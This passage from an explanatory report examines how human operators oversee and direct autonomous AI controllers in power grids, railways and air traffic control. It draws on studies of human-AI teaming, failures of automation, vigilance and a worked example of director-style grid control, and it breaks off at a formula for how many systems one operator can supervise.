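The same three researchers have since used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

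The two results are strikingly similar, given how much the AI systems differ. The newer and larger set of studies gives little sign that human-AI pairs are improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that pairs were getting better. If controllers keep improving, more of them will outperform their operators at the task itself, and adding a person has tended to hurt performance in such cases.

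Dividing the work may produce better results than having the person and the AI make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had only three experiments that divided the work, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. These results give some indirect support to director-style control, which also divides the work. However, Vaccaro and colleagues call their findings about types of process exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

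Laboratory studies may also understate how well people can perform. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback afterwards on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

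When people saw both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, human-AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by about 0.3, although the estimate is uncertain enough to include no gain. Pairs did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31, when people saw explanations but not the correct answers. No study deliberately gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference might have another cause. Still, it makes sense that explanations would help only people who have learned when to believe them.

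Operators with years on shift have far more practice than these participants, but they don't automatically get better feedback. When an operator stops a switching action, nobody sees what the action would have done. The operator may believe that the override prevented a problem when it only wasted some wind power. Companies can supply part of the missing feedback by replaying the case in a simulator with the controller's original choice.

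### What happens when the automation stops

Most of these experiments concern single judgements, but infrastructure companies also keep operators in case the automation fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only interpreting data, or does more of the work within a stage. When automation failed, operators tended to perform worse if its degree had been higher. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder.

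The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and checked whether results rose or fell with the degree of automation. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (always worse with more automation) to +1 (always better). Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51), but performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the job by hand, got worse (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29). Workload tended to fall too, but not consistently across studies.

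The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from interpreting information to choosing or carrying out actions. In the six experiments that covered this change, the figures were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Any company that moves from a tool that flags overloaded lines to a controller that reroutes the power makes the same change. But apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a warning and not a reliable estimate. The method was also coarse, since it counted whether differences were statistically significant and ignored their size.

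In terms of the benefit model, the lumberjack effect reduces the value of having an operator on standby, much as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Professional crews have produced different results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a simulator of an entire nuclear plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews coped with a fault.

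Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also question the evidence for the trade-off. Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who weren't students, and those four show little sign of it. Only one of the four compared performance after a breakdown, and it found no difference between degrees of automation.

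Their other simulator studies support the same conclusion. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one from 2009 in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost touch with the plant and had experts examine 17 probable cases, but they did not find the drop in performance they expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure handling, workload or situation awareness. However, most participants in that study were engineers working alone, not licensed crews.

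Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2020 study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the computer support itself fails or gives wrong instructions. In the study, a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the support kept working, and good support could well help a crew deal with that fault.

They also object that the study had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference, and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch as automation increased, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

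### Why the results may differ

For anyone planning to use an autonomous controller, the most important difference between the studies is probably what failed. A lightning strike on a line while the controller is working properly resembles the nuclear experiment, and automation may leave the operator with more attention to spare. A controller misreading the grid is closer to the laboratory studies, in which the automated help stopped or was wrong.

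The participants and tasks also differ. Licensed operators know how a plant should behave, so they can notice that something is wrong without being told, and crew members can check each other. Most of the students had learned their task shortly before the experiment. Operators following a procedure also go through the plant step by step, even when a computer does some of the steps, which might explain why their awareness rose. They don't get that step-by-step view when a controller reroutes power without alerting them.

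But realistic, full-scope studies tend to be small because licensed crews are scarce and simulators are expensive, and small studies often miss real effects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to get enough data while keeping some of the realism by running three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks.

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, describes an experiment in a complex control environment that also favours automation. Participants reported less workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. As in the nuclear study, however, the experiment tested disruptions to the system rather than faults in the automation.

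The evidence would be much stronger if someone tested enough professional crews with a controller that sometimes makes mistakes. Until then, a grid company would be wise to assume that its operators will be worse at taking over from a more autonomous controller, without putting a number on how much worse. It has less reason to assume that they will be worse at handling a storm while the controller is working.

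### Where people add something

Operators often know things that never reach the controller. Mussi and colleagues describe railway staff checking an AI's new schedules against context that the system lacks. For instance, a station manager might phone to say that a platform is dangerously crowded just as the controller is about to send another full train there. The controller's decision is wrong only in light of the call, so more computing power would not help it detect the error.

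Research on software agents gives some experimental support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which AI agents operating a computer did better when a person could step in to guide them. The conditions favoured the human, since the agents were weak by today's standards and the users knew best what they wanted. But a grid operator who has just spoken to a repair crew has a similar advantage in knowledge.

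People can also help simply because they make different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. According to Berger and colleagues, gains like this are well documented when the human and AI judgements are independent and a formula combines them. An operator who sees the AI's plan first does not give an independent judgement. Where there is time, a company could ask the operator to choose a remedy before revealing the AI's.

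The case for relying on people in unfamiliar situations is weaker than it sounds. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI may behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in its training, while people can reinterpret the problem and improvise, but they did not test this. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that tested a simple version of the idea, using examples unlike the AI's training data in three difficult tasks. The human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone.

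That isn't conclusive for infrastructure, because an odd example in a laboratory task is far less extreme than a cascading blackout. But it does suggest that a person has no advantage in a new situation without some knowledge or skill that applies to it. An engineer who understands why voltage rises can reason about a pattern that no one has seen before, but a new recruit who knows only the controller's screens probably can't.

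The case for having people decide trade-offs between aims is different. Mussi and colleagues give examples such as making one train punctual by delaying another, or weighing the damage an event would do against its probability. Suppose a grid controller can remove a 1% risk of a local blackout by wasting a large amount of wind power. It can estimate both quantities, but how much wind power the lower risk is worth depends on what the company and the public care about. Often there is no correct answer from which to calculate a catch rate, so the experiments above provide little evidence about this role. An operator can set the preference once, as a priority, instead of applying it to each action by hand.

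### Where people lose

Operators' most obvious weakness is that they are slow, which was decisive in the last minute of the Iberian blackout. Pressure also worsens the decisions they do have time to make. Sharma and Pursiainen, drawing on crisis research, say that people under stress misjudge more often, attend to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. A catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon is therefore probably too high for a storm, when several alarms sound at once and errors do the most harm.

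Routine checking is a poor use of people even when the cases are carefully chosen. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that sent 122 test questions to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, where no correction was needed. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

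The result comes from test questions rather than switching actions, but it matters for any controller that passes doubtful cases to a person. Even a good rule for picking those cases adds little if the operator then adopts the controller's answer. This is another reason to let the operator form a view before seeing that answer, although there may not be time in an emergency.

Large sets of options are also hard for operators, because there are too many to check. Mussi and colleagues note that the number of possible actions grows with the size of the network. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed have more than a million combinations, and an operator who simulated one per second would need about 12 days to try them all. A controller can compare far more combinations than a person can, though it does not search them all either.

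The operator can still check the chosen plan for obvious trouble, such as a hospital losing its supply or a line exceeding its limit, but usually can't tell whether a much better plan exists. So the catch rate may be decent for dangerous plans and close to zero for merely wasteful ones. If the operator rejects a plan because it looks strange, there is also a fair chance that it looks strange because the controller found something a person would have missed.

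### Keeping someone to answer for it

An operator who reduces value in the model may still have a reason to be there, because someone has to answer for what happens, as Marot and colleagues argue. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and it then makes sense to ask how much the AI improves on people alone.

One objection is that the operator may be blamed for something no operator could have prevented. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) studied how the public assigns blame in air traffic control and driving. They surveyed 321 people in the UK and then a nationally representative sample of 1,042. They described three arrangements, with the AI as a tool, a trainee or a manager.

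People generally trusted the human more than the AI and blamed the human less. The exception was the trainee arrangement, the middle level of automation, where they blamed the human more. An operator who approves or monitors a controller's actions has much the same role as the trainee's supervisor. Mei and colleagues studied opinions about described situations, and courts and accident investigators may judge differently. But a company that puts a person beside a controller to reassure the public should expect the public to blame that person first when something goes wrong.

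Holding an operator responsible is fair only if the operator could have acted differently. The operator needs the right information on the screen, enough time to decide before it is too late to act, the authority to intervene and the training to know when to. Someone with 30 seconds to approve a plan that the controller picked from a million may have the authority but effectively lacks the rest, so their approval mostly protects whoever designed the arrangement from blame.

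Removing the operator does not solve the problem either. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing decisions to an autonomous system makes it less clear whether its designers, its operators or the infrastructure's owners are responsible. A company can reduce this uncertainty by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. The operator might answer for the priorities set during a shift, the engineers for the limits they programmed, and the managers for choosing an oversight mode that left no time to object.

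The model can also estimate the loss from keeping a person accountable. In the worked example with the better controller, having a person review every action adds a loss of 0.17 per decision and takes up the person's time. Most of that loss comes from false overrides. The company could avoid many of these by making the operator answerable for the goals and limits and reserving overrides for cases where the operator knows something the controller does not.

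## Designing director-style control

Mussi and colleagues worry about the vigilance and skills of passive supervisors, but they make only a conditional case for the director role. They accept that some tasks may suit full automation. Where a person still plays a critical part, they call directing AI agents, which then divide up the work, "one possible way" to keep that person active.

They also argue that people commit to a role only if they find it meaningful, which requires seeing what their work achieves and how it fits with the AI's. They complain that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring instead. A director's tasks at least belong together, because the person who sets the grid's goals for the evening also finds out whether it met them.

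This argument is untested, and its weak point is the assumption that directing works well because passive supervision works badly. An operator who gives two directions in an eight-hour shift and watches a screen in between still spends most of the shift monitoring.

### What AI4REALNET has published since

AI4REALNET, the research project behind the paper, has so far reported more about the agents than about the people who would direct them. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, covers the year to September 2025. According to the report, the project's agents can now negotiate with each other under human supervision, "defining the role of the human 'director'". It mentions no trial of operators in that role, although the project has prepared 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators, and protocols for measuring workload and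 trust that it could use in one.

In May 2026, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* listed no deliverables or papers with titles about the director. AIODP, a European platform for AI research, lists the project as running until March 2027, so results may still come.

Some 2026 research concerns controllers that a director might one day use. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) applies a partly hierarchical form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to rescheduling trains. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) addresses switching and power station output together on the project's grid benchmark. Directors need capable agents, but a controller's benchmark score doesn't measure how well a person directs it.

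The closest thing to a design for the role comes from TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and much of the German one. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Operators have plenty of time when they plan far ahead, but the forecasts disagree, and by the time the problem is clear they have to hurry.

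Koster and colleagues therefore sketched a different way of working for each period. After a sudden outage, the operator tells the AI which region to look at and gives it less than five minutes to return options with their trade-offs. For problems later the same day, the operator fixes the layout of one substation, has the AI plan around it, checks the remaining congestion, and repeats. For the next day, the operator picks two forecasts that disagree and has the AI test whether a plan made for one would also work for the other.

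These designs, including the screen, are still proposals, and nobody has yet measured whether they improve decisions. The operator remains responsible for carrying out the chosen plan, and so directs the AI's planning but not its actions. This makes the approach a cautious middle option between advice mode and a true director role.

### Functions an operator can call by name

A director and the agents need a common vocabulary. The best-developed one comes from team sport, where a captain calls a play that the team has rehearsed. The play sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour, and the players work out their own movements within that range.

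Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, built a control system called a playbook around this idea. They argue that the supervisor and the automation must share a model of the work as a hierarchy of tasks. On a power grid, "relieve the north line" might branch into "change the substation layout" and "raise local generation", and each branch would end in commands to particular machines. The supervisor can hand over a whole branch or specify individual steps within it. Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning drone missions.

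Researchers tested play-calling in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directs a team of robots. Depending on the interface, players could call automated plays, steer robots by setting points for them to move to, or do both. The experiments gave early evidence that delegation helps one person supervise several robots. Researchers also used a computer model of the players' work to compare eight interfaces for teams of four and eight robots. The model's results mostly matched those of an experiment with people. Modeled workload was higher with eight robots than with four, and generally higher when players could only set points.

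Part of the reduction in workload may come simply from giving fewer commands, since workload was also fairly low with an interface that had no plays but addressed all the robots at once. Workload was high with the interface that left the most choices to the player, particularly with eight robots. A flexible playbook takes effort to use because the operator has to decide how to delegate before delegating anything.

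RoboFlag is also an easier test than a power grid, because one robot's move doesn't automatically push another off course, whereas switching one line immediately changes the flow on others. Air traffic controllers raised this problem in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), a study in which a small group of Swedish experts tried out a digital assistant.

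In one scenario, the assistant offered to take over a flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. The controllers saw little value in this because they couldn't tell how the assistant would react if one of the other aircraft asked for a new route, which might happen at any moment. They also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most conflicts and handed back only the difficult ones.

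They then designed a function they would accept, with the instruction "probe direct routes, report when available". In their example, a flight from Norway to Poland has to wait, sometimes for 30 minutes, until it can turn onto a shorter route without crossing a restricted area. The assistant keeps checking with a tool that controllers already use, and reports when the shorter route is clear of the restricted area. The controller then needs about ten seconds to check for other traffic. The group trusted the assistant to look for restricted areas but not for conflicts between aircraft. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that the group was really trusting the familiar tool.

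A grid company could start its playbook the same way, with clearly bounded functions that use tools its operators know. "Tell me when the east line can go out for maintenance" is a good early candidate. "Relieve the north line" is harder because it changes flows elsewhere. Its playbook entry should state which equipment it may use, how long it usually takes, which limits it never exceeds and how to stop it.

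### How the agents divide the work

The agents that carry out the named functions can divide the work in a hierarchy or as equals. In a hierarchical system, a high-level agent splits the goal into subtasks and passes these to agents that control equipment. In a distributed system, each agent manages its own part of the network, exchanges messages with its neighbours and makes its own decisions. Mussi and colleagues point out that distributed agents fit the way railways and grids already divide their territory between regional control centres.

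They consider both hierarchical and distributed control easier to understand than one large black box. A hierarchy separates the overall aim from the details, while each decision in a distributed system is small and local. But an operator can understand every local decision and still miss their combined effect. For example, the agent for Region A could relieve its own lines by pushing power through Region B while Region B's agent does the reverse. A hierarchy makes such conflicts easier to prevent and gives the director a single place to send a direction. But if the high-level agent misinterprets that direction, every agent below it works towards the wrong goal.

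Recent systems built on large language models mostly use a hierarchy. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), an engineer asks for a study, such as the effect of disconnecting one line in a test grid. A planning agent breaks the request into tasks based on the available tools, and the engineer checks the plan before other agents carry it out. The agents ask for approval again when the study starts a new round of work. These agents only run calculations, so a poor plan wastes time but doesn't overload any grid equipment.

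Agents that act need a separate check. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews Grid-Agent, a system that fixes violations of grid limits. One of its agents only validates remedies. The system tries each remedy in an isolated environment and can undo it before accepting it. On a live grid, testing a remedy beforehand matters more than being able to undo it. When the Czech operator switched off line V208, it had only three seconds to reverse the mistake.

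### What a direction has to contain

Mussi and colleagues illustrate hierarchical control with the directive to "reduce the load in Region A by 20%". In their example, the operator receives this directive with an explanation of how starting local generators and rerouting surplus power would achieve it. In director-style control, the operator gives the directive, and it could be misunderstood because "load" can mean the power that customers use or the power that the lines carry. Starting a local generator reduces the power that the lines bring in but leaves customers' use unchanged.

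Suppose that Region A uses 500 megawatts. Local power stations supply 100, and three lines bring in the other 400. Each line can carry 200. If one line disconnects, the other two have to carry 400 between them, which is exactly their combined limit. At 16:30 the operator decides that this is too tight for the evening and wants to bring in 20% less, or 320 megawatts. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

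| Part of the direction | What the operator enters | What might happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce imports from 400 to 320 MW | The agents cut customers' use by 100 MW |
| Region | Region A, without overloading its neighbours | The overload moves next door |
| Limits | Disconnect no customers, and keep every line within its limit after any single loss | The agents meet the target by cutting off a factory |
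| Priority | Burn as little gas as possible | The gas plant does all the work while the battery sits idle |
| Duration | 17:30 to 20:00 | The battery does all the work and is empty by 18:30 |
| Reporting | Warn if imports will exceed 325 MW | The operator finds out from an alarm |

The agents may trade one priority against another, but they must not break a limit to satisfy a priority. The operator should also be unable to relax some limits in a hurry, such as the thermal limits of power lines.

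Operators should not have to fill in six fields while a line overheats. A company can store most of them in advance, so that the function "reduce imports" comes with its usual limits and reporting rules, and the operator enters only the region, the amount and the times. The system should still display the complete direction, in megawatts and clock times, before acting, because a misunderstanding is easiest to correct then.

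### From the instruction to the switches

The region has a battery that holds 80 megawatt-hours and a gas plant that can add up to 60 megawatts. The battery can sustain at most 32 megawatts for two and a half hours, so the gas plant has to provide at least 48 of the 80 megawatts needed. The high-level agent chooses 50 megawatts from gas and 30 from the battery, which leaves 5 megawatt-hours in reserve.

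The agent then simulates the loss of each line. If the east line disconnects, the north line would have to carry 210 megawatts, or 105% of its limit. The agent finds a switching action in a substation, where connecting a circuit to a different busbar (the metal bar that joins circuits together) would move 20 of those megawatts to the south line and bring the north line down to 95% of its limit.

The plan that reaches the operator has three actions:

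1. At 17:00, the gas plant starts to raise its output, reaching 50 extra megawatts at 17:30.
2. At 17:25, the substation agent moves the circuit to the other busbar.
3. At 17:30, the battery starts to supply 30 megawatts.

Because the gas plant needs half an hour, the operator has to decide by 17:00. An operator who receives the plan at 16:35 has 25 minutes to study it, change it or try something else. The agents don't need the same permission for every action. The battery can stop at any moment, so its agent can go ahead unless the operator objects. Moving the circuit might be harder to undo, so the company could require approval for that step alone.

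At 17:15 a fault at the gas plant limits its extra output to 35 megawatts. A useful progress report starts with the effect on the goal, which is that imports will be 335 megawatts instead of 320, and then gives the cause and the choices. The battery could make up the difference by supplying 45 megawatts, but it would be empty by about 19:15. The operator knows from a phone call that a large factory will stop work at 19:00, which will cut consumption by 35 megawatts. The battery can then drop to 10 megawatts for the last hour and supply 77.5 megawatt-hours in all. The operator enters the factory's closing time, and the agents revise the plan.

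An operator who stops trusting part of the plan should be able to take over only that part. The operator might take over the gas plant by phone and leave the battery to its agent, which must then treat the gas plant's output as a given. If that isn't enough, the operator can also set the battery's output and, as a last resort, operate the switches by hand. The screen has to show who controls what at every stage. Otherwise the operator and an agent might both correct the same shortfall, or neither might.

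Now suppose the operator had also ruled out the gas plant. The battery alone can hold a reduction of 32 megawatts until 20:00, which is 8% instead of 20%. The agents can't meet the direction without disconnecting customers, and a limit forbids that. They should refuse before they act, name the limits that conflict and offer the nearest alternatives. The operator could allow the gas plant, pay factories to use 48 megawatts less, accept 8%, or keep the full 20% for one hour. Starting anyway would be dangerous because the battery would run down while the operator believed the problem was solved.

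### What directors control in other industries

On the railways, the nearest equivalent is adjusting settings. Besides train priorities, the supervisors that Mussi and colleagues describe could change the delay thresholds and the way the system recalculates the timetable. A low threshold, such as two minutes, would make the AI replan often and move passengers between platforms for small gains. A threshold of ten minutes would keep the timetable stable but let delays spread. These settings apply to every train until someone changes them, so they suit a general policy but are a clumsy way to deal with one overcrowded platform.

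Telecom companies want to go further in the same direction. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026) describes AI agents that observe, plan and act across a mobile network without human approval for each action, while people keep control of policy and exceptions. Soldani works for Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese network with more than 10 million subscribers, where automation already detects faults, steers traffic and manages capacity. The paper promotes the company's own approach, and the fully automated network is still a goal. Policies written in advance belong to command mode, but they become director-style control when staff rewrite them during an incident.

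Air traffic researchers have tried dividing aircraft, rather than levels of work, between the human and the computer. De Rooij, Borst and colleagues dislike having a human delegate to automation and then check the result, because controllers may have to redo the analysis to know whether to accept it. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), they propose that the human and the computer each take full charge of different flights. The controller would still do the whole job, but for fewer aircraft. The control centre in Maastricht is developing a similar system, in which the computer would take the routine flights.

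Six professional controllers from Maastricht tried the idea in a 90-minute simulation with 15 to 30 aircraft in their airspace at any time. The system suggested which flights to give to the computer, but the controllers could delegate or take back any flight whenever they liked. Most of them largely ignored the suggestions. They delegated at least half of the flights present and sometimes all of them. Together, they kept flights under manual control for only 23% of the flying time.

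However, they still issued 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight back for less than a minute to give it a more direct route, which the computer couldn't do. Delegating more flights wasn't associated with lower workload, though workload was low throughout. They trusted the automation very little at first, but more as they watched it perform well. Their main complaint was that it didn't show where it would start or end a climb.

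The experiment had no comparison group and no wind or radio calls, so it mainly shows that controllers can work this way. It also shows how hard it is to keep the computer's share of the traffic separate from the controller's. The computer resolved conflicts between the flights delegated to it, but the controller was responsible whenever a delegated flight came too close to a manually controlled one. One such conflict surprised a controller, who had not noticed the delegated flight in "a sea of blue aircraft".

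A grid is even harder to divide this way because its regions share every large disturbance, while flights far apart barely affect each other. Dividing the equipment works best where the connections are weak, for instance when an operator runs one lightly connected region by hand while agents run the rest.

### Two methods for designing the role

Mussi and colleagues say there is no general recipe for designing this kind of cooperation, and they recommend combining two methods. Both start with the physical laws and rules that limit how the work can be done, whoever does it, and only then divide the tasks between the person and the machine.

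Ecological interface design makes the limits on action visible on the screen, so the operator can see which actions are possible instead of calculating them. For Region A, a display might plot the gas plant's extra output against the battery's and shade every combination that keeps imports at or below 320 megawatts until 20:00. At 16:30 the shaded area covers only 48 to 60 megawatts of gas. When the fault limits the plant to 35 megawatts, the shading disappears, and the operator can see that no combination of gas and battery output will hold the target until 20:00, even before the agents suggest anything.

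The Joint Control Framework deals with timing. Designers list everything that the person and the AI perceive, decide and do, and place each item on a chart. Time runs along the chart, and six levels of abstraction run up it:

- physical: the state of a switch or a line
- implementation: a specific sequence of actions
- generic: a reusable type of plan
- values: measures such as cost and safety, and the trade-offs between them
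- goals: what the operator is trying to achieve
- frames: what kind of situation this is, such as congestion or maintenance

In the example direction, the operator sets a goal and the agents work out how to implement it. The gas plant fault is a physical event, but the operator needs to know how it threatens that goal. An alarm that reports only the fault leaves the operator to work out its effect on imports at 19:15. Designers can use the chart to find that gap before anyone builds the screen.

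The charts also show how much work directing involves. In Koster and colleagues' pattern for a sudden outage, the operator performs seven of the eleven steps: noticing the alert, deciding to act, looking at existing plans, choosing what to study, setting the limits, reviewing the results and picking a plan. This is a lot to do while a line is overloaded, so a designer might reduce the work by having the AI start a standard study as soon as the outage occurs.

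Both methods rest on good reasoning, but the evidence that they help is weaker. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have measured how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situation awareness. De Rooij and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers' acceptance of a computer's advice depended more on whether the advice matched their own strategies than on how transparent it was. Designers therefore have to test a clear display with operators, as they would any other display.

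### How directing goes wrong

A direction can fail because a word such as "load" is vague, and language models add another risk. An operator can type a request in ordinary words, and the model will usually turn it into something that looks precise, which makes a wrong guess harder to notice. The system can repeat the direction in numbers, but this helps only if the operator reads them, so it should also highlight whatever it had to assume.

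Agents can also meet a clear goal in a way that nobody wanted. They might bring Region A's imports down to 320 megawatts on time by draining the battery that the next shift needs for the morning peak. The operator didn't mention the morning peak because any colleague would have thought of it. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training, where many operating preferences and safety requirements are hard to express as the numerical rewards from which a controller learns.

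Their remedy is to have a language model judge some of the controller's behaviour during training, before the controller runs anything, while human experts correct the model's doubtful judgements. This could teach a controller general habits, such as leaving some charge in the battery. It can't cover a preference that first arises tonight, so the operator still has to check the plan for side effects. The plan should make that easy by stating what it uses up, whom it affects and whether it reaches the target.

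Directions also cause trouble when they stay in force after they are needed. If the limit on Region A had no end time, it could still be in force the next day, when another operator wants to send more power through the region and can't see why the agents refuse. Directions should expire, and the incoming operator should get a list of those still active.

Directing may also take more effort than it saves. An operator who can fix a problem with one familiar switching action has little reason to define a goal, set limits and review a plan. Controllers in the Maastricht experiment seemed to follow this reasoning when they took a flight back, gave it one instruction and returned it. Directing is worth the effort when the work is long or involves many small adjustments, such as holding imports steady for an evening.

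The slowest failure is the loss of detailed knowledge. An operator who always asks for "20% less" may forget which substation layouts are awkward and which gas plant starts late. Directors need that knowledge to spot bad plans. Without it, they will give directions that sound reasonable but approve plans with serious flaws.

### Does directing only move the problem up a level?

Bainbridge's argument seems to apply to directors almost as well as to monitors. The designer has automated the switching and left the director to choose the goals, which nobody could automate. The agents pick a plan from more possibilities than the director could check. When they fail, the director has to do the switching by hand after months without practice. If software learns to suggest good directions, the director will end up approving those suggestions, as in approval mode but with larger decisions.

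Defenders of the role can reply that a director knows what the system is supposed to be doing. A monitor who sees a circuit move to another busbar has to guess the reason, while the director asked for lower imports and can check whether they are falling. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. What they have delegated helps determine what the automation should report to them. In Region A, the system should report when imports will miss the target, but not everything the battery does.

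Directors also keep practising part of the job. They act on the process and see the results, as Bainbridge thought operators must, though at a distance. Someone who chooses between gas and battery power every evening learns how quickly each responds and what happens when one falls short. The fall-back gives directors more practice, because they can take over one machine without taking over the whole region.

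This is a good reply when the goal is wrong or a single part of the plan fails. It is much weaker when all the agents stop together, because setting goals does not teach an operator to switch a substation by hand. The company has to provide practice in manual switching separately.

The Maastricht experiment also counts against the reply. The controllers there had an active role and chose which flights to delegate. All of them still said they paid less attention to those flights, although they knew they remained responsible for them. Directors may likewise understand the goal well but lose track of what the equipment is doing.

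A fair test would give two groups of trained operators the same controller, with one group directing it and the other monitoring it, and then introduce both a plan that serves the wrong goal and a complete breakdown. The directors should notice the faulty plan sooner. If they were no better than the monitors at taking over after the breakdown, directing would not have solved Bainbridge's problem.

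## Setting how much one operator oversees

Air traffic researchers ran a similar test around 2000, comparing controllers who directed aircraft with controllers who only watched them. They wanted to predict the effects of Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. The results matter for staffing because companies are most tempted to give operators more systems when automation leaves them little to do.

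### Too little to do

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events over time, declines when people watch a display on which very little happens, but researchers disagree about how fast. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) cites radar and sonar studies in which the decline usually took around two hours, and another study in which it came sooner.

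In 2001 Metzger and Parasuraman reported an experiment with 18 air traffic controllers that compared active control with passive monitoring in a simulation of Free Flight, in moderate and heavy traffic. The researchers measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected potential conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other), as well as their mental workload, their memory for aircraft positions, and how well they accepted flights and handed them on. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored and when traffic was heavy. The researchers recommended leaving controllers the authority to keep aircraft apart.

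Detecting conflicts is similar to catching a controller's errors, so the result suggests that a passive role lowers an operator's catch rate. Willems and Truitt's own experiment, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, helps explain why. Sixteen controllers from 12 control centres each worked four half-hour simulations. They controlled the traffic in two and monitored it in two, with a new aircraft arriving every minute or every two minutes. Now and then a researcher phoned with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answer.

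When controllers actively controlled traffic, they answered about as fast in heavy traffic as in light traffic. When they monitored it instead, they answered more slowly, and much more slowly when traffic was heavy. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions afterwards. Yet they rated their awareness as no worse than in active control, and their workload as lower. If a company asked such operators whether they could take on more, they would probably say yes.

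Active control may protect awareness less than the response times suggest, since two supervisors who watched those sessions thought awareness suffered in heavy traffic. Half an hour is a short time for vigilance to decline, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two roles, and rotating operators more often might not be enough.

Taking work away from operators isn't always harmful. Willems and Truitt also cite experiments on removing the paper strips controllers use to track flights. These supported the view that reducing controllers' work can maintain or even improve their thinking, even though they interact less with the task. The effect probably depends on whether the work removed involved decisions or was only clerical.

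*Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller* (Hilburn and Pekela, 1999) summarises four more studies. Workload seemed to depend more on the amount of traffic than on whether aircraft were flying under Free Flight, and controllers had difficulty monitoring aircraft that kept themselves apart. If the same holds for power grids, letting an automated controller do the switching won't free an operator to watch twice as many regions. With twice as many, the operator would be monitoring under a heavy load, which was the worst condition for awareness in Willems and Truitt's experiment.

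### How many systems fit into an operator's time

Fan-out is the number of automated systems one operator can attend to before neglecting some of them. Research on controlling teams of robots offers a simple formula:

fan-out = (time a system can run unattended ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

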